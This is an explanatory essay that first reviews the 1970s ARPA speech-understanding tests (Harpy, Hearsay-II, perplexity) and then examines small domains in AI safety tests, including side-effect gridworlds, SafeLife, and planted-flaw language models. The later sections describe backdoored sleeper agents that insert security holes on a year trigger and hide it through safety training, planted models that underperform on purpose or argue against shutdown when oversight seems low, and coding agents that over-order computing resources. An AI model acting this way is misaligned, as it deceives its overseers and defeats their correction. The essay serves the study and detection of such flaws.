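When the project began, researchers had almost no experience with machines for connected speech, in which people run words together without pausing. A study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed specific targets to be met by 1976, which *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists. A system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room, through a good microphone and with slight tuning for each speaker. It should have a 1,000-word vocabulary, with a "highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task". It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that performs 100 million instructions per second.

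These goals fixed the number of words but not how freely a user could combine them. Each laboratory chose its own task and wrote its own grammar, so it could make its test easier by allowing fewer sentences and still report a 1,000-word vocabulary. According to *Report on 1977 ACL Panel on Speech Understanding and Computational Linguistics* (Petrick, 1977), the test speakers read aloud sentences that fitted the grammar. The systems therefore did not have to cope with sentences outside their grammars.

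Harpy was developed at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where the task was to search a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. A user could say "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?" or "List those articles." The vocabulary had 1,011 words, counting plurals and other forms separately. The grammar used narrow categories such as author, topic and year instead of general ones such as noun, so it could allow an author's name after a word like "by" without allowing every other noun. On average, 17 different words could follow a given word.

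The goals also defined success by meaning. Erman and colleagues counted a sentence as understood if the system produced the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript, so missing a word didn't count as an error if it made no difference to the query.

### How Harpy worked

Before anyone spoke to Harpy, a program called a compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations of the words and a set of rules about word boundaries into one network. Erman and colleagues illustrate the process with a tiny grammar:

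sentence = please help M, or please show M Q

M = me, or us

Q = everything, or something

This grammar allows six sentences, such as "please help us" and "please show me everything". The compiler first turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path from start to end is an allowed sentence. Here "please" leads to "help" and "show", and a path can reach "everything" only through "show".

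The compiler then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, whose nodes were labels for short speech sounds. Neighbouring words change each other's sounds (many people pronounce "did you" as "didja"), so the compiler applied the boundary rules where two words met. The finished network for the 1,011-word language had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10 computer.

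When a user spoke, Harpy divided the sound into segments and compared them with a stock of 98 stored sound patterns. It then looked for the path through the network that best matched the whole series of segments. Let m(n, i) be how well node n matches segment i, with higher values for better matches. The best score of any path that reaches n at segment i is

S(n, i) = m(n, i) + max S(p, i − 1)

where the maximum is over all nodes p that lead directly to n. Harpy only had to remember the best path into each node, since a worse path into the same node could never overtake it.

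Following every node would still have been slow, so after each segment Harpy dropped all nodes whose score was more than a fixed amount below the best one, a technique known as beam search. Suppose the path "please help" has a score of 52 and "please show" has 47. If the permitted gap is 10, Harpy keeps both, and a clearly spoken "everything" at the end can still make "please show me everything" the winner. If the gap is 3, Harpy drops "please show" and can't recover it. Harpy's developers set the gap by trial and error. In practice the program had to match only about 3% of the nodes, or roughly 450. It kept more paths when the sound was ambiguous than when one path was clearly ahead.

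This design depended on a restricted language. With 17 possible successors per word, the CMU grammar allowed about 17,000 pairs of neighbouring words. If any word could follow any other, there would be more than a million pairs, and the boundary rules might apply to each of them. Reddy, who led the CMU group, acknowledged in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy's network needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words with more complex syntax. He did not think this limitation was insurmountable, and his group was already working on a version that kept most of the network on disk.

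### Hearsay-II and the work at IBM

CMU entered a second system, Hearsay-II, which did the same task and processed the raw sound in the same way as Harpy. Its developers kept each kind of knowledge in a separate program, called a knowledge source. One proposed syllables, for example, another proposed words, and another checked whether a series of words fitted the grammar. They communicated through a shared database called the blackboard. Each knowledge source had a condition that triggered it and an action that added or changed a hypothesis on the blackboard. A scheduler ran whichever waiting action it estimated to be most promising.

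Erman and colleagues trace how Hearsay-II recognised the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The system proposed words that might match parts of the sound, joined the most plausible adjacent words into short sequences, and extended these with words that the grammar allowed. It also considered sentences beginning "are Reddy cited by". It stopped searching at step 38 and chose the correct question.

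Hearsay-II's early guesses were poor. The words it proposed from the sound alone included only about 75% of those actually spoken, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among some 20 competitors. Hearsay-II therefore had to consider many alternatives, but each step took so much computation that it often had to drop some of them early. Harpy had done most of its computation in advance and could keep more alternatives.

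In return, developers could add or remove a knowledge source without rebuilding the rest. Reddy writes that Hearsay-II's designers also wanted it to respond sensibly to sentences that did not fit a predefined grammar, which Harpy could not do. The test did not measure this, because the speakers read only sentences that fitted the grammar.

IBM's speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, worked outside the ARPA project. Erman and colleagues note that the group's goals called for little reliance on the strong constraints of grammar and task that the ARPA systems exploited. The group estimated from examples how likely words were to follow one another. Such a model gives a low probability to an unusual word order that Harpy's network would rule out entirely.

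Both approaches descended from James Baker's Dragon system at CMU, first demonstrated in 1974. Dragon represented speech as a Markov network, in which each step from one state to the next has a probability, and searched all paths in parallel. Across a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how he analysed both systems and then built Harpy, which kept Dragon's single network but left out the transition probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths.

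Lowerre could leave out the probabilities and still meet ARPA's goals, probably because the grammar already excluded most wrong words. A method whose main strength was predicting likely words would have had little advantage on this task. IBM did not take part in the 1976 comparison, so nobody knows how its system would have ranked.

### The results of 1976

The laboratories tested four complete systems. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and answered questions about travel plans. The System Development Corporation (SDC) built a system for retrieving data. The Stanford Research Institute also developed a system, but it ran only with a simulated acoustic component, so it has no result here. Erman and colleagues reproduce these figures from a 1979 report:

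| System | Task | Branching factor | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, looser grammar | Document retrieval | 46 | 26% |
| HWIM | Travel planning | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 105 | 76% |

All four systems had vocabularies of about 1,000 words. Only Harpy clearly met the goals, and it used roughly a tenth of the computing power they allowed. Petrick reports nearly the same error rates for the two CMU systems and 57% for HWIM.

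The low branching factor of Harpy's language can't fully explain why it won, since SDC's system had only about half HWIM's branching factor but made more errors. The laboratories also used different tasks, speakers and recording conditions. The two CMU systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, had about 20 training sentences from each speaker, while HWIM and SDC's system had no such tuning. Erman and colleagues therefore treat only the CMU systems as directly comparable.

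BBN's own tests better show how much the language mattered for HWIM. With a vocabulary of 1,097 words and an estimated branching factor of 196, HWIM got 41% of sentences exactly right. With 409 words and a branching factor of 67, it got 48% right. Cutting the branching factor by two thirds removed only a small part of the errors. Although 67 is still twice Harpy's branching factor, HWIM seems unlikely to have matched Harpy with an easier grammar alone.

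In 1977 members of three of the teams discussed why CMU had done so much better. They agreed that its grammar was much more restrictive, but they also mentioned its faster programs and better planning. BBN's HWIM took about 1,350 times as long as the speech, or some 40 minutes for an average sentence. BBN could process ten sentences a night, whereas CMU could process ten an hour and so learn from many more mistakes. The small domain also helped by making Harpy faster to run, and so faster to improve.

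The comparison between Harpy and Hearsay-II has its own weakness, because CMU tested Harpy on 184 sentences from five speakers but Hearsay-II on only 22 sentences from one. An error of 9% on 22 sentences is two mistakes, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. Reddy also reports that Hearsay-II, using the same grammar as Harpy, misunderstood 16% of about 100 sentences from the training data, which makes Harpy's lead more convincing.

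The size of Harpy's lead also depends on how sentences are scored. In the figures that CMU presented to the 1977 panel, Harpy transcribed 91% of sentences perfectly and Hearsay-II 73%, a gap of 18 points. When sentences were scored by meaning, the figures were 95% and 91%, a gap of 4 points. Many of Hearsay-II's mistakes evidently did not change the database query.

Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, attributed Harpy's greater accuracy mainly to its wider search, better rules for word boundaries and more thorough tuning. Harpy could search more possibilities because it compiled a restricted language in advance. Its better boundary rules were a result of how the two projects happened to develop, and Hearsay-II could have used them as well. The results therefore do not establish that compiled networks are better than cooperating knowledge sources, even for this one task.

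### One system on five languages

Comparing one system across several languages avoids most of these problems. Erman and colleagues ran Hearsay-II with different vocabularies and grammars, using 34 sentences. They report the fanout, which is the average number of words that could come next at each point in the test sentences:

| Vocabulary | Grammar | Fanout | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | Most restrictive | 10 | 5.9% |
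| 500 words | Most restrictive | 18 | 5.9% |
| 1,011 words | Most restrictive | 36 | 11.8% |
| 250 words | Looser | 17 | 20.6% |
| 250 words | Loosest | 27 | 20.6% |

Quadrupling the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words under the most restrictive grammar raised the number of misunderstood sentences from two to four. Loosening the grammar while keeping the vocabulary at 250 words raised it from two to seven. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few sentences, but the 1,011-word language produced fewer errors than either of the looser 250-word languages. This suggests that vocabulary size, the most prominent figure in ARPA's goals, was a poor guide to difficulty.

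Processing time followed the same pattern. For sentences that Hearsay-II understood, processing took twice as long in the 1,011-word language as in the easiest one, and 3.4 times as long in the loosest 250-word language. The main 1976 results also suggest that the grammar affected performance. When CMU gave Hearsay-II a looser grammar with the same number of words, its error rose from 9% to 26%, or from 16% to 26% in Reddy's figures.

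A domain also includes the speakers and their equipment, which can affect the error rate even when the vocabulary is only ten digits. Harpy got 2% of words wrong when Reddy's group tested it on strings of digits. With sound patterns that were not specific to the speaker, the error rose to 7% across 20 speakers, and it reached as much as 11% over the telephone.

### From branching factor to perplexity

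The experiment also showed a problem with measuring difficulty by fanout, the average number of words that could come next. The 1,011-word language had the highest fanout of the five but only a middling error. Erman and colleagues explain that most of its choices came in a few places. Up to 300 words could follow words such as "about" or "on", but there were few options elsewhere. The loosest 250-word language had a lower fanout, but its uncertainty was spread more evenly.

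For example, two languages might each have only four-word sentences. In language A, a sentence can begin with any of 81 words, and the first word determines the other three. In language B, any of ten words can appear in each position.

| | Options at each position | Average | Possible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 81, 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 81 |
| Language B | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10,000 |

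The average number of options makes A look twice as hard as B, even though a recogniser for A only has to tell 81 sentences apart and can use the sound of all four words to do so. Perplexity ranks B as harder. If all the options are equally likely, perplexity is the geometric mean of the number of options, which is (81 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) = 3 for A and (10 × 10 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 10 for B.

In 1977, Jelinek and his IBM colleagues Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker (the developer of Dragon) introduced perplexity to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. It suited their approach because it does not require a grammar that classifies sentences as allowed or forbidden. Adding rare words to a vocabulary also may raise it only slightly.

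The ARPA figures show that the field needed a common measure of difficulty. For what appears to be the same 1,011-word grammar, Erman and colleagues give a branching factor of 10 in their description of Hearsay-II and 33 in their comparison of the four systems. CMU's representative gave 9.53 at the 1977 panel, and the average over test sentences was about 40. HWIM's branching factor of 196 is about six times 33 but more than 20 times 9.53, so how much harder its task was depends on which figure is used. As late as 1980, Erman and colleagues wrote that there was no agreed way to adjust for such differences.

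Perplexity does not fully measure difficulty either. Bill Woods, who spoke for BBN at the panel, stressed that difficulty also depends on how distinct the allowed alternatives are. A choice between "till" and "tell" has the same perplexity as an equally balanced choice between "till" and "Feigenbaum", but it is much harder to make by ear. The 1971 goals had let laboratories choose their words to some extent, which could have made the alternatives easier to tell apart, but CMU and BBN both reported that they had not done so.

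### Did Harpy advance speech recognition?

The project's steering committee considered it a success. Its summary report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), concluded that the work had shown it was feasible to program a computer to understand connected speech, and cited Harpy's 91% sentence accuracy. Reddy called the project one of the few examples in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget.

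Magerman (1994) took nearly the opposite view in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, writing that Harpy satisfied the letter of its ARPA contract but violated its spirit, because it relied on brute force that would fail with a larger vocabulary and domain. He thought the field was no closer to automatic speech recognition than before the project began. He used the term "Toy Problem Syndrome" for the general mistake of trying to solve a broad class of problems by studying a single simple example. The resulting solution works on that example but offers no way to extend it to the rest of the class.

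Magerman was largely right about the network. Reddy had already acknowledged that it was hard to extend, and Erman and colleagues expected trouble fitting more complex kinds of knowledge into it. The charge about the contract's spirit is less fair, since the goals set by ARPA's study group explicitly asked for an artificial syntax and a constrained task.

The claim that the field was no closer is too strong. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, note that beam search, which Harpy introduced, was for decades the most widely used efficient search technique in speech recognition. They also consider combining several kinds of knowledge in one searchable graph to be the field's most important architectural development. Harpy's network was an early graph of this kind. Later systems, including those built on hidden Markov models, could use both ideas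 without restricting users to a short list of sentence patterns.

Magerman's history also understates how much the two traditions overlapped. Dragon used a Markov model at CMU in 1974, and Harpy grew out of Dragon, yet Magerman presents the statistical approach as a revolution that followed the ARPA systems and traces it to a seminar in 1980. Neither side of this argument is neutral, as Magerman wrote his thesis with close support from IBM's language modelling group, while Baker built Dragon and Reddy led the work on Harpy.

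It was reasonable to let a recogniser use context. Woods described experiments in which the speech scientists Ken Stevens and Dennis Klatt tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. They identified 70% to 75% of the individual sound segments in isolation, some of them only partly. When they could also use a computer program and their knowledge of English, they got 96% of the words right. The comparison is loose because one figure is for segments and the other is for words, but it suggests that even experts need context to make sense of the sound. Harpy's weakness was that its developers had to write its context in advance, as a list of allowed sentences.

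ARPA compared whole systems on one size of task, so the results could not show which parts of Harpy would last and which depended on the small domain. Huang and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the domain small. In 1976 the fastest computer available for routine speech research was a PDP-10 with four megabytes of memory, which was adequate only for highly constrained tasks with low branching factors. If the test had used unrestricted language, every system might have failed, and the results would not have ranked the methods either.

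A sequence of tests with increasingly loose grammars would have been more informative than a single target. The laboratories had some of the necessary material. CMU had written a family of grammars and BBN had two vocabularies, but each used them to study its own system. Don Walker, the Stanford Research Institute's representative on the panel, complained that the emphasis on a working system had prevented work on many promising lines of research. Meeting the target also did not guarantee further funding. An audience member asked whether anyone had a government contract to continue work on speech recognition. The panel knew of none, although some more general contracts might include it.

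## Domain size in safety tests: small worlds and planted flaws

A safety test can have a small domain in two ways. Some tests put an agent in a world with so few situations that a program can list them all, much as Harpy's network listed every sentence a user could say. This favours methods that depend on a complete list of situations. Other tests measure whether a method can find a flaw that researchers planted in a language model through narrow training, which favours methods that detect traces of that training.

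### The box in the grid

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds for side effects and seven other safety problems. In each one, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten squares.

In the side-effects world, a box blocks the shortest path to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. It can also take a slightly longer path and push the box to the right, which leaves open the option of pushing it back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The researchers judge it by a second score that it never sees, which subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety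 Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for the two paths:

| Path | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Short path, box in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Longer path, box to the right | 43 | 43 |

An agent that only maximises its reward will put the box in the corner. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, which became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores. A designer who knew about the box could penalise that one mistake. The research problem is to prevent it with a general rule that is not specific to boxes.

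### Counting the states that remain reachable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a rule based on what the agent can still bring about. At every step, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. An older choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, with 0 for yes and 1 for no. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

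d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken. Ignoring the agent's position, the room has 2³ = 8 possible states, all reachable at the start.

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Older penalty | Relative reachability |
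|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

Under the older penalty, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability penalizes each further vase, but half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty would still be 0.5 for the first vase but less than 0.001 for the tenth, so it soon becomes too small to matter.

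The older penalty fails on the box task for the same reason. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that both paths are irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of it. The older penalty is at its maximum either way, so the agent takes the shorter path, which pushes the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because a box stuck there rules out every state in which it is somewhere else. On Krakovna and colleagues' scale, where 0 meant the corner and 1 meant the safe path, relative reachability scored close to 1 and the older penalty scored 0.

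This calculation is practical only in a small world. The box task has a six-by-six grid, so even if every square were open, the agent and the box could occupy only 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or about 1.6 million values, which a computer can easily calculate. A hundred vases have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, which makes about 10⁶⁰ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They acknowledged that the exact method was intractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states instead.

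The choice of task can change the ranking of methods even among small grids. Krakovna and colleagues built another grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under relative reachability but not under the older penalty. The older penalty passed only because it was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no influence. With the starting-state baseline, the older penalty would therefore rank first on a benchmark consisting of the sushi task and last on one consisting of the box task. Relative reachability passed both tasks when the baseline was what would have happened without the agent.

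Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. It penalises an action a for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward, n is the number of other goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. If many of them reward having the box in various places, pushing it into the corner incurs a large penalty. AUP also solved the box task. With one goal for each state, AUP becomes much the same as relative reachability, but a designer can choose a small n.

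These grids probably favour formal penalties over methods that learn what people care about. A coloured square in a corner is worse than the same square elsewhere only because of the hidden score, so knowing that people value intact vases doesn't help.

### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much larger test on Conway's Game of Life. In this game, a dead square comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square survives only if two or three are. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red patterns. Fragile green patterns lie in the way. Damaging them does not affect the reward, but the safety score measures how much damage the agent does.

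The benchmark levels have 26 × 26 = 676 squares. If each could only be alive or dead, there would be 2⁶⁷⁶ arrangements, or about 10²⁰³. Some levels also contain spawners, which create live squares at random. Wainwright and Eckersley note that nearly every state an agent visits in such a level is unique, which makes penalties based on reachability particularly hard to use. They thought relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

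They tried a simpler penalty, λ for each square that differs from its starting state. For the building task, the results were as follows, with performance and damage both given as a share of the possible maximum:

| Level | λ | Performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Without spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
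| With spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In still levels, the penalty prevented much of the damage with modest drawbacks. In levels with spawners, it also punished the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. A strong penalty reduced the damage there mainly by stopping the agent from doing its job. In the removal task with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of the random yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to bring the level closer to its starting state.

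Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then took AUP to SafeLife. They had to change it first. Learning values for random goals defined over such large images would have taken far too much experience, so they trained a small neural network to compress each view of the level to a single number, and used that number as the only extra goal. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a version of Wainwright and Eckersley's simple penalty:

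| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Reward with AUP, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Removal | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

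AUP clearly worked outside the grids for which Turner had developed it, but it beat the simple penalty on safety only in levels where something moved by itself. A benchmark of still levels that scored only side effects would have favoured the simple penalty. Turner and colleagues explain that in still levels, counting changed squares nearly measures the damage score itself.

### Side effects after language models

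Turner wrote on his website, TurnTrout, in October 2024 that this work had not yet mattered for artificial general intelligence. He had expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning and robots, but it came from language models. He argued that a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to take a request to clean the room as permission to break vases, though it might break some by accident. He had been much more hopeful in an earlier essay series on the site, which gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, at least for agents below human level.

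The problem remains. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 48 incidents in which AI coding assistants caused direct financial loss, most of them because an agent ordered more computing resources than the job needed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how research on such agents has mostly moved to tests with simulated tools and to guards outside the model, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) generalises AUP's penalty by replacing its calculated values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models.

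### How researchers plant a flaw

Researchers train a planted-behaviour model, often called a model organism, to have a known flaw. They choose a bad behaviour and the condition that should trigger it, collect examples of both, and train an ordinary model on them. They can then test whether a detection method finds the flaw. Such models are also the usual targets in auditing games, in which teams search for a model's hidden objective.

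*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such models, all built on the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaves only when its system prompt suggests that oversight is low. One stops after completing about 25% to 60% of a list of tasks, and another argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system. Each model has a matched control, trained on the same user prompts but always with good answers. Researchers can use the control to check whether a method reacts to the flaw or only to the extra training.

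The best-known models with planted flaws come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One version writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Such behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the behaviour and trained the model on them, it could get better at recognising its trigger and so hide the flaw.

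### Probes on the sleeper agents

Detecting the same flaw from inside the model turned out to be easy. Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a linear probe could tell in advance when a sleeper agent would misbehave. A linear probe is a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. To find one, the researchers took a question such as whether the model is a helpful AI, paired it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text:

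v = (mean activation for worrying answers) − (mean activation for reassuring answers)

score of a prompt = (activation at the end of the prompt) · v

The pair contained no code, no year and no security holes, but the probe built from it alone could distinguish coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

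The researchers then checked whether the probe's meaning mattered. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, which suggests that it responds to the planted flaw. But probes made from unrelated questions with definite answers reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Nobody could have picked out that random direction without already knowing which prompts were bad, but its success still means that the two groups of prompts lie very far apart inside the model. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts.

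Anthropic's researchers warned that this separation might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without such training. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also raises the possibility that the sleeper agents are too simple a test. A crude probe looks almost perfect on these models, so a more careful method has hardly any room to do better. But testers who only read the model's answers would find nothing wrong unless their prompts happened to mention the right year.

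### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the artefact extends well beyond sleeper agents. They examined 33 models with planted beliefs or behaviours, made from seven base models by four procedures. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Others had learned to give dangerous financial advice, to express a love of cats, or to keep a word secret in a guessing game.

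The researchers fed 10,000 random web texts to each model before and after the narrow training, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words):

δ = mean(activation after training − activation before training)

The web texts were unrelated to the flaw, yet when the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the narrow training data. For the cake model, these words included "culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of δ to a model's activations, the model produced text much like its narrow training data, so a request for a joke could produce cake recipes.

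To measure how useful this is, they asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. One version received the results for δ and could ask the model five questions, while another worked without them but could ask 50.

| | With δ, 5 questions | Without δ, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose of the training identified | 91% | 39% |
| Specific details identified | 30% | 1% |

With δ and no questions, GPT-5 still identified the broad purpose of 82% of the models. Questioning did well only on the guessing-game models, which openly explain the game they are playing. A benchmark built from the other models would greatly favour methods that compare activations over methods that question the model, but much of that advantage might disappear if the flaw had arisen in another way.

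Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every document in the cake model's training data is about baking, so a slight, constant bias towards baking can reduce the model's error. They tested this by replacing the component of the activations along δ with the original model's component. This worsened predictions on the narrow training data in all three models they tried and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them.

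If so, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Minder and colleagues added different amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's guesses received an average grade no higher than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. With two ordinary texts per document, text produced with δ was hardly closer to the training data than normal answers were. But the added text also made the models learn the false fact less well. In the smallest Llama model, the smallest amount of added text removed the traces but noticeably weakened learning of the false fact, while the other two models were much less affected. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, and caution that other artefacts may remain.

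The way researchers train their planted models is therefore part of a benchmark's definition, although few conclusions mention it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a study by Szablewski and colleagues in which the results of interpretability methods depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. The paper proposes checking how natural planted models' activations are, as well as whether the models show the intended behaviour.

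### What counts as a deceptive example

A benchmark for deception detectors also needs correct labels, and labels based on planted flaws are less certain than they seem, because training can guarantee what a model does but not why. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* distinguishes strategic deception, in which a model acts because of what someone will come to believe, from a conditioned reflex. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the dog. A detector that reliably caught strategic deception might not react to such reflexes, and would then do badly on a benchmark made of them.

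Prompting a model to deceive raises a different doubt, because the model may treat the prompt as fiction. If it does, it may have no intention to deceive for a detector to find. The paper, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that most of the models they asked judged the situations in the MASK honesty benchmark much less plausible than system prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

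A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and under ordinary questioning it kept insisting that it was. They concluded that it probably believed this, in which case labelling its answers as lies would be wrong. By contrast, asking Gemini to stop roleplaying in a MASK scenario almost always made it drop its character.

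Some benchmarks try to avoid questions about intention by detecting lies more broadly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part of Liars' Bench in which an answer counts as a lie if the model is told to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This makes labelling easy, but an instructed lie may be quite unlike one that a model tells for its own reasons. Using the model's written reasoning as evidence of intent has a similar weakness, because every case in which the model doesn't write down its plan would be labelled honest.

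### The case for small tests

The same difficulties are a good argument for small tests. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses models with planted flaws because the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. A researcher who has planted a flaw knows at least what the model was trained to do, can make a matched control, and can easily repeat the experiment. Without sleeper agents, researchers could not have tested the probes, and Anthropic would not have learned from its tests with random directions how unusual those models were.

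Small worlds allow similar precision. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents know when looking something up will do harm, compares each decision with the best one, which is possible only if the best decision can be calculated. Krakovna and colleagues also argued that their grids isolate each kind of bad behaviour, which would be harder in a complicated environment.

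Leike and colleagues described their grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complex one. This argument is convincing for the older reachability penalty. The penalty fails on the box task because it treats all irreversible changes alike, and it would do the same in a factory.

The argument is weaker when the large test measures something different from the small one. A penalty on every change can't distinguish moving a box from wedging it in a corner, so it should fail the box task. But it caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of SafeLife's three still tasks, and a developer who had rejected it after the grid test would have missed the method with the lowest damage score on those two tasks. The grid test was arguably still the better guide, because SafeLife's score penalises any change to a green pattern, whether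 or not it can be undone.

### Which results carry over

Few researchers have tested whether a result from a small domain holds in a larger one, and the results are mixed. AUP's general idea worked in SafeLife as it had in grids, but a finding about how many random goals to use did not carry over. In the grids, more random goals led to fewer side effects, and one grid needed about five. In SafeLife, a single goal worked well, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why more than two worked poorly. Their main comparison tested agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate experiment on the easiest building task, they gave agents a new level every time, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than using no penalty at every setting they tried.

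Anthropic's probes worked on all the sleeper agents tested, across different base models, triggers, training methods and bad behaviours, including insulting the user. But all of these models had a planted trigger, so the results provide little evidence about flaws that arise in other ways. Minder and colleagues compared narrow training with the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Narrow training left readable traces, training on a whole subject area left weaker, partly readable ones, and broad training left few or none.

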